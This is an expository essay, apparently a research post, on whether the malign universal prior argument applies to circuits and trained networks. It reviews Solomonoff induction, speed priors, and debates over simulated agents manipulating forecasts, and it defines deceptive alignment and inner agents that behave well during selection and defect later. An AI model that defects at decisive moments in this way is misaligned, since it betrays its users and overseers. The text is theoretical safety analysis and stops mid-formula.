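# Does the malign universal prior argument apply to minimal circuits and trained neural networks?

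## Background: priors over programs, circuits and networks

The malign universal prior argument is a thought experiment about an idealised method of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some of those short programs compute whole worlds with reasoning inhabitants, who could come to steer the method's predictions for their own purposes. A prior is malign if agents steer its predictions in this way at moments that matter. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because it needs unlimited computing power. But people do search large spaces of predictors and keep whatever did well on past data, and training a neural network is a search of that kind. This raises the question of whether the problem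 also affects predictors that people can build.

### How data reweight a prior

Here, a predictor is any rule that takes the data so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. A prior over predictors gives each one a weight before any data arrive. We update the weights with Bayes' rule by multiplying each one by the probability its predictor gave to what happened, then rescaling them so they again add up to one. The forecast for the next item is the average of the predictors' forecasts, using the current weights.

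Weight can be measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Take two predictors for a string of 0s and 1s. *Coin* gives each symbol probability one half, and its description takes 20 bits. *Ones* always predicts 1, and its description takes 26. If every extra bit of description halves the weight, *Coin* starts 6 bits ahead, at odds of 64 to 1. Each 1 that arrives reduces that lead by one bit, because *Ones* gave it twice the probability that *Coin* did. After six 1s the two are level, and their weighted average gives the next 1 a probability of 0.75. After ten, *Ones* leads by 16 to 1 and the probability has risen to about 0.97. A single 0 would permanently reduce the weight of *Ones* to zero, because *Ones* gives that symbol no probability.

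Now add *Switch*, which behaves exactly like *Ones* for the first thousand places and predicts 0 from then on. Suppose it takes 36 bits. *Ones* and *Switch* make the same predictions for the first thousand observations, so those observations leave the odds between them at 1,024 to 1, where they began. When two predictors agree on the whole past but differ about the future, the odds between them depend only on the prior, and the malign argument relies on such cases.

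### The universal prior

Solomonoff's prior fixes the weights by program length. Choose a universal machine *U*, meaning a computer that can run any program at all. The universal probability of a string *x* is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. (It counts each program once, without any useless bits tacked on at the end.)

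Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive these weights by counting. Take all bit strings of a large length ℓ and treat them as equally likely, so that each has weight $2^{-\ell}$. A program that needs only *L* bits ignores the rest of its string, so $2^{\ell-L}$ strings encode the same program with different padding, and their total weight is $2^{-L}$. Equivalently, *M*(*x*) is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x* when coin flips generate its program. The preference for short programs therefore follows from weighting all bit strings of the same length equally.

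The prior can handle random data even though every program in the sum is deterministic. For example, one short program copies the rest of its own text to the output, so it can reproduce any random sequence included in that text. This adds one bit of program length per bit of data, the same penalty that *Coin* had above. Rathmanner and Hutter state that, in general, *M* equals a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses up to a constant factor, where each hypothesis has weight $2^{-K}$ and *K* is the length of its shortest program.

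The mixture is a very good predictor. If a computable process generates the data, the total deviation of the mixture's forecasts from the true probabilities, over the infinite sequence, is provably at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is now the complexity of the true process. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 693. This bound limits the sum of the errors but does not determine when the errors occur.

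However, *M* cannot be computed. Computing it would require knowing which programs eventually print *x*, and no general procedure can distinguish a program that prints *x* after a billion years from one that never does. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes how to approximate *M* from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to the estimate when it prints *x*. The estimate rises towards the true value, but nobody can know at any stage how large the remaining error is.

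Program length also depends on the choice of machine. A program for one universal machine will run on another if an interpreter is added to the front, so moving to the second machine lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of that interpreter. This constant matters here, though theorists usually ignore it because it does not grow with the data. A constant number of bits is a constant *factor* in weight, so a 100-bit interpreter can change the odds between two programs by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They ask for a "natural" machine that does not favour particular strings in this way, but concede that no rigorous definition of natural exists. An argument that depends on which of two particular programs is shorter therefore also depends on the choice of machine.

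The formula does not include running time. A 500-bit program that prints its first symbol at once and a 500-bit program that first simulates a galaxy for $10^{100}$ steps have the same weight. In *Open question*, a short forum post on whether the problem could also arise in small circuits, Christiano (2018) attributes the trouble with Solomonoff's method to "too much compute". He presents this as an intuition, but it suggests an obvious remedy, which is to penalize predictors for the computation they use.

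### Circuits, and what a step of computation costs

Circuits are the clearest case in which a limit on size also limits computation. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) defines a Boolean circuit as a network of AND, OR and NOT gates through which signals run from the inputs to the outputs without looping back. Its size is the number of gates (Arora and Barak also count the input nodes, which makes little difference), and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Because there are no loops, each gate works once per input, so size caps the total work. A three-line program can run for a century, but a circuit with a thousand gates performs only a thousand elementary operations per input.

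Programs and circuits can be converted into one another with a known overhead. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a task in *t* steps, then circuits of order *t* log *t* gates can solve it too. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, credits this theorem to Pippenger and Fischer and also gives the converse, that a machine can evaluate a circuit of *s* gates in order *s* log² *s* steps. Arora and Barak sketch why the first direction works. They rebuild the machine so that its reading heads move on a schedule that does not depend on the data, which adds the logarithmic factor. The machine's state at each step then depends on only a few earlier states, at places known in advance, so a small block of gates can compute it. The circuit consists of one such block per step, wired together, with the program's text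 included as constants. A 500-bit program that runs for a trillion steps becomes a circuit of around 40 trillion gates, up to a constant factor.

That figure is only an upper limit, and the smallest circuit for the same task may be far below it. A circuit handles inputs of one fixed length, and its designer can wire answers into it. Arora and Barak give the extreme case of a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each input length, that no program can answer in general. The circuit for any given length only needs the right answer, a single bit, wired in. In less extreme cases, where a long part of a computation gives the same result for every input, a circuit can store that result instead of computing it.

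Gate count and description length are also quite different. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) builds a version of the unrolled circuit so regular that a short type label and an address of about log *T* bits, where *T* is the running time, identify any gate. A very simple program can work out from the label and address which gates feed it. For a trillion steps, the address is 43 bits. So a circuit with tens of trillions of gates can have a short description, and a prior that penalizes description length will give it relatively high probability, while a prior that penalizes gate count will give it almost none.

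The lookup table, a stored list of answers, is at the other end. Any yes-or-no function of *n* input bits has a circuit of order $n2^n$ gates that only looks up the answer. Nearly all functions allow little improvement on this, because there are far more functions than small circuits. Arora and Barak use this counting argument to show that, for *n* ≥ 100, almost every function needs at least $2^n/(10n)$ gates, which is more than $10^{27}$ at *n* = 100. Any circuit of feasible size must therefore exploit some regularity in its task.

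Adding two 32-bit numbers shows how the different measures pull apart.

| Method | Description | Time | Gates as a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first number, as many times as the second number says | very short | up to 4 billion rounds | over 100 billion if unrolled |
| School addition, right to left with a carry | short | 32 positions, one after another | a few hundred |
| Carry lookahead, which works out the carries in parallel | longer | a number of rounds that grows like log 32 | more than school addition |
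| Lookup table | enormous | one lookup | beyond $2^{64}$ |

Which of the first two methods has the shorter program depends on the machine. If the program for counting by ones were one bit shorter, the universal prior would give it twice the weight of the other, despite the 4 billion rounds it takes to run. If speed were the goal and there were plenty of parallel hardware, carry lookahead would be the best choice. A search for the fewest gates would end up near school addition, which is slow because each position needs the carry from the one before, making the circuit deep. The shortest, fastest and smallest methods differ even for a task as simple as addition, so applying a conclusion about one of these criteria to another requires a separate argument.

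### What training a network selects

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic units with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights would fit the examples equally well but disagree about new inputs, and training ends at one of them. The procedure reaches some functions much more readily than others, as though it had given them more weight beforehand, and this tendency is called the network's implicit prior. Nobody wrote that prior down, and there is no known formula for it comparable to the one for *M*. Christiano thinks nearly all realistic learning procedures contain a strong preference for simplicity, and he gives the example of weight sharing, where a network uses the same numbers in many places. Sharing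 shortens the description of the network without reducing the computation it performs, so in that respect it is closer to the universal prior than to a count of gates. A different similarity prompted *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. A hypothesis can gain weight because many different codes produce it, and many settings of a network's weights may likewise produce one function. The post calls its remarks on networks very preliminary, and for now "prior" is an analogy when applied to trained networks.

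### Inner agents, and two meanings of "deceptive"

A program, circuit or network selected by a search might contain a process that pursues goals, called an inner agent. Christiano used the older word "daemon" for a goal-directed reasoner that happens to be motivated to predict well, perhaps because it has realised that only good predictors survive the selection. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced "mesa-optimization", the term later writers mostly use, for the case where a learned model is itself an optimizer. In that paper the model itself does the optimizing, whereas in the malign prior argument the agents live in a world that the program computes, and the program as a whole need not have goals. Neither account gives a precise test for whether a circuit contains an agent. Christiano considers this the most serious difficulty in his problem,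 because it is hard to say exactly what one would be proving.

"Deceptive" has a stricter and a looser meaning in this literature. The stricter one concerns motive. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses "deceptive alignment" for the case where an inner agent has modelled the training objective well enough to pursue it as a means to something else, without adopting it as its own goal. The looser meaning covers any policy that performs well under the conditions of selection and turns harmful under others, whatever its motive. *Switch* would be deceptive in the looser sense if its change at place 1,001 did damage, even though it does no reasoning. An agent that behaves well for strategic reasons and never gets an opportunity to act otherwise is deceptive in the stricter sense, but its behaviour would not reveal this. A proof that a small circuit has no room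 for scheming would therefore not show that it behaves well on unfamiliar inputs, nor would failure on unfamiliar inputs show that a circuit is scheming.

The universal prior includes every program, weights each by its length alone, and sets no limit on running time. When circuits are ranked by size, every gate counts against them. A trained network has a fixed amount of computation, and nobody has fully described which functions training favors. Whether the malign prior argument applies to these bounded predictors depends on which features of the universal prior it requires and whether the predictors share them.

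## How agents inside programs could control a universal prior

Christiano's argument concerns a predictor that people rely on. In his example, someone connects a camera to an AI system, records the camera's output as a string of bits, conditions the universal prior on that string, and bases economically important decisions on the forecasts. This person hopes to find a program that computes our universe and reads off the bits at the camera. Vlad Mikulik, who restated the argument in 2018, calls such a program the intended generator of the string.

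The laws of physics may take up little of that program. It also has to locate the camera, by picking out the Earth among the planets and the sensor among everything on the Earth, and translate physical events in the sensor into 0s and 1s. Christiano therefore expects the intended program to be fairly long. A shorter program might then print the same bits by a roundabout route.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which every letter of code must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the built-in command `exec`, which runs quoted text as code. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would not benefit from it, because they would run through `exec`. By analogy, the shortest programs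 in the universal prior could run through a simulated world whose inhabitants predict our camera's output.

### The argument in steps

1. Some very short programs compute entire worlds. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could run a physics rich enough for life. The prior charges nothing for running time, so the computation can go on for as long as life needs.
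2. Goal-directed life evolves in such a world and spreads, until at late times it controls most of what happens there. The literature calls these agents consequentialists, meaning only that they have preferences and act on them.
3. The agents work out their own physics and find that some programming language expresses it in very few bits. They conclude that anyone whose universal prior uses that language gives weight to what happens in their world.
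4. A program that prints a string from a world needs a rule for reading it out, such as "report the state of this cell at every thousandth tick". The agents cannot see which rule their program contains. They list the shortest rules and take control of the places that those rules read.
5. They study which civilizations use universal priors for important decisions, and they send the strings that those users have observed. Programs that contain the agents then match the users' data and keep their weight.
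6. When a user reaches a decision that the agents care about, they send a continuation that serves their own purposes.

To support step 5, Christiano considers the distribution *q* of all the strings that people anywhere feed into a universal prior when something important depends on it. No other distribution earns a better average logarithmic score than *q* on strings drawn from *q*. Agents who send samples from *q* will therefore gain weight as data arrive, on average over all such uses. This holds only for agents who control their world's output, and much of the later dispute is about whether any could.

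Step 6 adds almost nothing to the length of the program. *Switch*, the predictor that changes its rule after a thousand places, needed ten extra bits for an instruction to change. The agents' program contains no such instruction because the change follows from their plans. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a malign predictor must be longer than a benign one.

The argument applies even if nobody runs these programs. Christiano said in 2021 that he had in mind a system that reasons about what the universal prior would predict, so the agents exist only as something it reasons about. They never learn whether their efforts worked. This also raises a problem in decision theory, because the agents have a reason to act only if their choices are suitably connected to what the user concludes about them. Christiano acknowledges that if no agents reason in this way, the argument fails.

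### Counting the bits

Suppose that the agents' world, its readout rule and their inclination to take part cost *a* bits together, and that the agents divide their effort evenly among *N* strings. Picking out one of those strings costs a further log₂ *N* bits. The agents' program then outweighs an intended program of length *L* if

$$a + \log_2 N < L.$$

Xu estimates the first term using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have expressed its rules in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu uses the 6-byte figure. A starting pattern in an 8 × 8 box takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes, and he allows 2 more bytes for the readout rule. The total is 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. His main reference point is that a pattern of 10 live cells can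 grow forever, but nobody has shown that any 8 × 8 pattern leads to intelligent life.

The user's data imply that someone uses the universal prior, that the decision is important, and that the prior is based on one particular machine. He estimates that the data contain a megabyte or more of information, so any program that survives conditioning on them is at least a million bytes long. The 1,000 bytes for a world with agents look negligible by comparison.

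The comparison supports the argument less than it appears to, because the odds between two programs depend on the difference in their lengths, not the ratio. A thousand bytes is 8,000 bits, and a gap of only 30 bits gives the shorter program about a billion times more weight. Agents at the top of Xu's range still win easily if the intended program really needs millions of bits to pick out its data, but they lose if it needs a few hundred. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher whose reply to Christiano appeared in 2021, made the same objection to treating 10 bits as a small penalty. Christiano accepts that whether the argument holds depends on these constants.

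### Why the agents gain by choosing their targets

The second term, log₂ *N*, depends on how selective the agents are. The universal prior has a different version for each universal machine, and a world with a short program in one version may need a very long one in another. The agents know their own physics, so they can work out which versions give their world a short program and devote all their predictions to users of those versions. They lose almost nothing by doing this, because they could barely influence users of the other versions.

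Xu guesses that between one user in a million and one in a billion has a version that suits any given world. Ignoring the other users multiplies the weight on each remaining target by a million to a billion, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which adds another 10 bits. Researchers call this kind of gain the anthropic update.

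Suppose a trillion strings serve as input to a universal prior. If agents tried to predict all of them, their program would need about 40 bits to specify each one. If they keep only the one in a million whose users have a suitable machine, and only the one in a thousand of those whose users have an important decision ahead, 1,000 strings remain and each takes about 10 bits to specify. Saving 30 bits gives the agents' program about a billion times more weight in the prior for those users, but the program no longer predicts any of the other strings.

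The intended program cannot be shortened this way. As Christiano notes, a camera that informs an important decision is no simpler to locate than any other spot on Earth. The agents understand importance and can use it to find the camera, so the program that contains them does not have to define importance.

This raises the question of why any particular user should be on the list. Xu replies that the argument requires only one simple world whose inhabitants want to influence that user, even if most worlds are too complicated or have uninterested inhabitants. Each version of the prior has its own simplest inhabited worlds, whose agents have a reason to target it. Mikulik also reads the argument as claiming that such influence exists, and he finds it very plausible that it affects some strings but doubts that it affects most.

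In 2020, a forum writer who posts as interstice argued that the part of the saving that comes from the choice of language was not real. Interstice called this part the "lexical update" and separated it from the gain due to importance. Christiano answered that agents who sample worlds using the user's own weights face exactly the same penalty for singling out our world as the intended program does, so the penalty cancels out in the comparison. The agents also know which prior the machine they are targeting uses. Interstice accepted the answer, although Christiano called his own view tentative. All of the figures for these savings are guesses.

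### Whether the agents can reach the output

The simplest readout rules may lie beyond any agent's control. In the Game of Life, a very short rule reports one cell from the first tick onwards, long before anything is alive. In our own universe, a signal from Earth can never reach most places. Christiano replies, and Xu repeats, that the intended program has the same difficulty, because it must skip billions of years before anyone switches the camera on. Long delays can also take few bits to specify. Naming an arbitrary tick among the first trillion takes about 40 bits, but naming the trillionth takes far fewer. Agents can prepare for a round number, whereas the camera's owners switch it on at an arbitrary time.

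Another rule might read a cell on every tick, faster than the agents could compute a forecast. The agents could compute their forecasts first and broadcast them later. If their physics does not let them change a cell that quickly, they can use the next simplest channel.

A writer who posts as X4vier pointed out that Christiano's argument requires the agents' channel to be much easier to specify than the camera, because locating the camera accounts for nearly all of the intended program's length. Christiano replied that the agents can choose the easiest channel available and that they also benefit from knowing the user's language and from concentrating on important decisions, and X4vier agreed.

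Cohen argues for a stronger conclusion, that the agents cannot do better than chance. He describes a Turing machine that keeps its world on work tapes and prints to a separate output tape that it never reads. The output therefore cannot affect the world, and the inhabitants have no evidence about what the machine is printing. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, there is also an otherwise identical and equally probable machine that prints 0. In a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, 80 instructions govern the output, and each could be "print 0", "print 1" or "print nothing". Even agents who understood everything else would face $3^{80}$ equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

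Cohen thinks the agents could infer very little. If they exist because someone finds their world's output useful, that output must resemble a data stream from a world with computers in it. They would then do best to carry on as usual. A deliberately false forecast would be a blind guess, and if they believed that their world lasts only while it predicts well, they would also expect a false forecast to end it.

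Christiano's answer to the point about twins relies on conditioning on the user's data. Suppose the data so far are *x* and the agents want the user to expect a 1 next. They send *x* followed by 1 as a train of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the readout rule decodes the frequencies the other way round, the program prints the opposite of every bit in *x*, and conditioning eliminates it. Any rule that decodes all of *x* correctly will also decode the last photon as 1. The chance of a mismatch halves the agents' initial weight, but it also halves the weight of the intended program, because a camera's signals could likewise be encoded either way. The odds between them therefore stay the same.

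Christiano also considers Cohen's 127 bits irrelevant, because none of the $3^{80}$ machines reads a camera either. Reading one requires many extra states, so he argues that the right comparison is between all the extended rules that happen to read the camera and all those that the agents could control. The agents need not know which of these rules is real. They can write their message in the highest-energy events in the universe, in star-sized clumps of matter, or in a quadrillion cameras. If their physics were the Game of Life, they could encode it in a single cell over successive ticks. The user's data, by contrast, might be patterns of magnetization on a hard drive moving through space. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any rule that reads the camera for which Christiano could not find a simpler one that a civilization could control. He concedes that the agents are at a disadvantage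 because they live later in history and in a world with more in it to read, but he considers both effects small.

Christiano's reply defeats the symmetry argument. Cohen conceded in the discussion that the agents are not completely ignorant, since writing a particular 1,000-bit string in their world makes the output more likely to contain that string. He still thought their influence would be slight, and the disagreement moved to how long the competing programs are.

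### An honest rival without agents

Cohen's main remaining argument is that a competing program could select important strings directly, by sampling from the universal prior conditional on a decision-maker somewhere relying on the string. It would save as many bits as the agents do, without ever manipulating the user. Christiano objected that describing a universal prior inside itself takes far more bits than describing a simple world. Cohen replied that the agents also have to describe it, through evolution and science, and he gave estimates.

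| What the program has to achieve | Cohen's best guess, in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly about a channel they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to send the strings of important users | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| The rival: select important strings directly | 30 | 18–100 |

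With his revised figure, the agents' route takes 81 bits and the rival takes 30. The rival would then get about two quadrillion times as much weight in the prior, and the user would be safe. But the low ends of his ranges for the agents add up to 44 bits, well below the top of his range for the rival. These ranges are his 50 per cent intervals for the figures he would give after another hour of thought, so his estimates can hardly settle which gets more weight.

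Christiano considered the estimates too high. The last two estimates for the agents' route imply that only one civilization in a million tries it, which he called surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also thought a program that searches worlds for important predictors must be longer than one that searches for a conspicuous sign agents could deliberately leave. Cohen put the two within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

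### Whether the agents would make the effort

The agents have limited computing power, even if the user's is unlimited. They must study a great many possible worlds to select their targets. X4vier suggested that they might prefer to use the resources for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Xu answers that the computation required is roughly fixed while the number of targets is large, and that some worlds will have computing power to spare.

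The agents can also take part only occasionally. A civilization that acts with a probability of 1 per cent loses about 7 bits of weight but reduces the resources it expects to spend by 99 per cent. It may lose hardly any influence. If the agents' programs outweigh the intended program by 1,000 to 1, they hold 99.9 per cent of the total weight, and acting only half the time reduces this to 99.8 per cent.

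Christiano thinks the hardest part for the agents is reproducing exact history. In some cases they could match the user's data only by recreating a particular past in detail, which would take great resources. He grants that this difficulty might make the universal prior benign when we condition it on real data. The difficulty would not protect a system that only reasons about the prior, because that system could not check the historical details either.

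The agents' efforts might also cancel out, because different civilizations want different things. For every world that pushes a forecast one way, another might push it back, and agents who foresaw this would not bother. However, each extra bit halves a world's weight, so a single simple world may dominate any given version of the prior. Civilizations with different values will also often care about different decisions. If 100 equally weighted worlds competed over one decision, Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, or that they could reach an agreement without communicating, by reasoning about one another. Christiano adds that cancellation cannot restore an honest prior, because influence takes little effort while honest programs hold most of the weight. This attracts more agents, and influence stops being worth the effort only once manipulators already hold a large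 majority.

Mikulik raised a different doubt, that the agents have little reason to put resources into manipulating the true universal prior if they expect nobody to act on it. Xu notes that widespread fear of manipulation could lead everyone to avoid the prior, leaving the agents nothing to manipulate. They would have a motive again if even some civilizations overlooked the danger.

### How much protection data provide

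In a review of Xu's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that the error bound on Solomonoff's method should prevent agents from keeping control of its forecasts. Agents who distort forecasts lose weight whenever those forecasts prove wrong, so with enough data they lose their influence. He adds that the bound holds only for computable worlds and fails if the world contains a copy of the predictor or reacts to its forecasts. He concludes that the method is malign only in particular settings, and he expects the problem to disappear once theorists know how to handle predictors that are part of the world they predict.

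Christiano replied that on some important decisions the user gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover from a catastrophe. Agents who can recognize those decisions may predict honestly everywhere else. The bound does not limit when errors occur, and one error may be enough to cause a catastrophe. But he agreed that the malignity of the prior would not matter if people could get feedback on every important decision and had time to correct mistakes, and he thinks the malignity is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

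### Wyeth's change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) moved from rejecting the argument to taking it seriously, without fully accepting it. He had assumed that the universal prior weighs evidence correctly. On that assumption, if the prior gave high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners interfere, we should believe the same, and its forecast would not be an attack.

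Conversations at a conference persuaded him that the prior has a specific flaw. Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under the prior, its data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it takes bits to explain why they come from a thinking machine's sensors. People need no such explanation, because they know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it.

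Wyeth calls the user's world Predictoria and the agents' world Adversaria. The agents in Adversaria simulate only decision-makers, so that hypothesis already implies that the data come from a decision-maker. The intended program needs extra bits to specify this. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who talked to Wyeth, goes further in her review of Xu's post and expects the problem in any sufficiently powerful AI whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also attributes the problem to beliefs about simulation rather than to this particular prior.

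Wyeth quotes a version of the accounting by Wei Dai, another forum writer, in which both worlds share the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions. A program for the real Predictoria consists of the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the planet, while a program for a simulated Predictoria uses Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. The two programs should be similar in length, because the simulation technology develops from the starting conditions and needs no description of its own. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, their combined weight is about a trillion times that of the real planet, an advantage of about 40 bits.

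Wyeth adds a term for the moment when Adversaria interferes. A short program can only specify a moment that has a short description, and fewer than $2^k$ moments have descriptions shorter than *k* bits. Such moments become rarer over time, so Predictoria eventually learns that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But it learns this slowly, and fear of interference could affect its decisions for many years, especially at important times.

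Wyeth's remaining reservations are about the number of conditions the argument requires. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it. Life must also arise fairly early, because Wyeth doubts that very late times can be specified as briefly as the argument needs. Adversaria's inhabitants must care about influencing other mathematically possible worlds, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They need a great deal of computing power, and they may need to coordinate with rivals in other worlds. None of them can compute the universal prior, which makes it harder for them to reason about one another. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the writer nostalgebraist also describes this limit as a gap in the argument. Predictoria, in turn, should be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about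 Adversaria at least approximately.

Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth does not think Adversaria starts far ahead of the alternatives, and it loses weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question matters outside theory.

### The premises

The table lists the argument's premises. "Yes" in the last column marks a premise that depends on programs being able to run for any length of time without losing weight in the prior.

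| Premise | Support | Needs unlimited running time? |
|---|---|---|
| Some very short programs compute worlds in which agents evolve | Short rules can produce rich behaviour, but the evolution of agents from them is a guess | Yes |
| The agents come to control much of their world and learn its physics | An analogy with humanity's possible future | Yes |
| Some agents want to influence other worlds and will pay to do it | A guess, which Wyeth doubts | No |
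| The agents can work out who uses the prior, with what data and for which decisions | Argument only; exact histories may cost too much even for them | Yes |
| They can control a readout rule that is much shorter than the rule for finding the real camera | Christiano argues for it; Cohen disputes it | In part, because the reading starts very late |
| Their whole route, including the choice of target, takes no more bits than the intended program or any honest rival | Guesses on both sides | Yes, because the comparison counts only bits |
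| The predictor does not assume that it is a physical part of the world | True of Solomonoff's method by construction | No |
| The user acts on a forecast before data can correct it | Depends on the use | No |

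## What a limit on running time does to the argument

Four of the eight premises behind the malign prior argument hold only if a program's weight in the prior does not fall with its running time, and a fifth partly depends on this. An obvious defence is therefore to give less weight to programs that run longer. How well this works depends on how many extra bits of program length a given running time counts as.

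### Three ways to charge for time

The mildest charge is logarithmic. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, written Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps it takes to print *x*. Doubling the running time costs one bit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, build a prior directly from this measure:

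$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The exchange rate comes from a way of searching through programs. In phase *i*, the search runs every program *p* of at most *i* bits for up to $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. A program that needs *t* steps therefore finishes in the first phase where *i* ≥ |*p*| + log₂ *t*. This makes Kt roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find a program and run it. A short, slow program can be easier to find than a long, fast one.

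Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior also penalizes running time logarithmically. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that a machine with limited resources generates our data. He postulates that the combined probability of all strings that no method can compute within time *t* should be at most inversely proportional to *t*. His prior is the probability that a machine driven by coin tosses prints a string beginning with *x*. The machine starts with an allowance of one step. When it exceeds its allowance, it tosses a coin; heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run. When it needs another bit of program, it tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. Each bit of program therefore takes two tosses, one to choose the bit and one to restore the allowance. Filan and colleagues prove that the resulting weight of a program *p* that takes time *t* is $2^{-2|p|}/t$,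 up to a constant factor.

A linear penalty is much harsher. It gives a program the weight $2^{-(|p| + ct)}$, where *c* is a fixed penalty in bits per step. A hard cap gives programs that finish within *T* steps their usual weight $2^{-|p|}$ and all others zero.

This example uses invented numbers. A 1,000-bit program simulates a world with agents in it and runs for $10^{120}$ steps. A 1,000,000-bit direct predictor prints the same data in $10^{15}$ steps. The table gives the total penalty for each in bits.

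| Limit | World simulator | Direct predictor | More weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (universal prior) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |
| Logarithmic, by Kt | 1,399 | 1,000,050 | Simulator |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2,399 | 2,000,050 | Simulator |
| Linear, at one bit per trillion steps | about $10^{108}$ | 1,001,000 | Direct predictor |
| Cap of $10^{15}$ steps | excluded | 1,000,000 | Direct predictor |

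The logarithmic penalty adds about 399 bits to the simulator and 50 to the direct predictor, which barely reduces the simulator's 999,000-bit advantage. The simulator would lose that advantage only if it ran more than $10^{300,000}$ times as long as the direct predictor. With a linear penalty, any rate above about $10^{-114}$ bits per step puts the direct predictor ahead.

A linear penalty on running time can also be too high. At one bit per step, the direct predictor's penalty is $10^{15}$ bits. If the data are a billion bits long, a program that stores them all and copies them out totals only a few billion bits, counting both its length and its running time. It therefore gets far more weight than the direct predictor, even though it doesn't help predict what comes next. A cap set too low has a similar effect. With either limit, the user needs some idea of how much computation good prediction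 takes.

A logarithmic penalty can still decide the outcome when the lengths are close. If the direct predictor needed only 1,300 bits, the simulator would lead by 300 bits in the universal prior and trail by about 49 under Kt. Christiano and Cohen disagreed about tens of bits, so a penalty of this size would outweigh their disagreement if the intended program were fast. But the intended program Christiano had in mind is also slow, because it computes our universe from the beginning before it reads the camera. If the agents' program takes a thousand times as many steps, its penalty is only 10 bits larger. The penalty mainly favors fast approximate predictors over simulators of every kind.

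Consistent with this, Xu expects in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a speed prior would reduce the agents' weight, because they must take over their world, learn its physics and simulate other worlds before they can predict anything useful. He adds that a world with very fast agents might still dominate. He also cites an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain a slower search, which becomes important for circuits.

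### Theorems about speed priors

Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, meaning that the strings no program can compute within *t* steps have a combined weight of at most 1/*t*. But a program that contains a billion-bit string can print it in a few billion steps, so the user's data always count as quickly computable. The theorem does not limit how much of the data's weight comes from slow programs.

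Another of their theorems compares fast and slow programs for the same sequence. Suppose that program *p* prints the first *n* symbols in *f*(*n*) steps, and that *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f*(*n*). As *n* increases, programs that need at least *g*(*n*) steps contribute a vanishing share of the weight. The proof bounds their contribution, relative to that of the fast programs, by

$$2^{|p|}\,\frac{f(n)}{g(n)}.$$

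For a direct predictor of a million bits, the first factor is about $10^{301,030}$, so the bound is informative only if the slow programs take more than $10^{301,030}$ times as long.

A simulator may also fall outside this theorem entirely. Suppose its world runs for $10^{120}$ steps before the agents start sending forecasts and then takes a billion steps per symbol, while the direct predictor takes a million. Over a long enough sequence, the initial delay becomes negligible and the ratio of running times settles at 1,000, a permanent penalty of about 10 bits. The theorem doesn't imply that the simulator's share vanishes in this case.

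The paper also contains the first proof of how well a speed prior predicts. Let *L* be the expected loss, over the first *n* symbols, of a predictor that knows the true process. If a polynomial-time computation can give the process's probabilities to within a constant factor, then predicting with $S_{Kt}$ adds at most

$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

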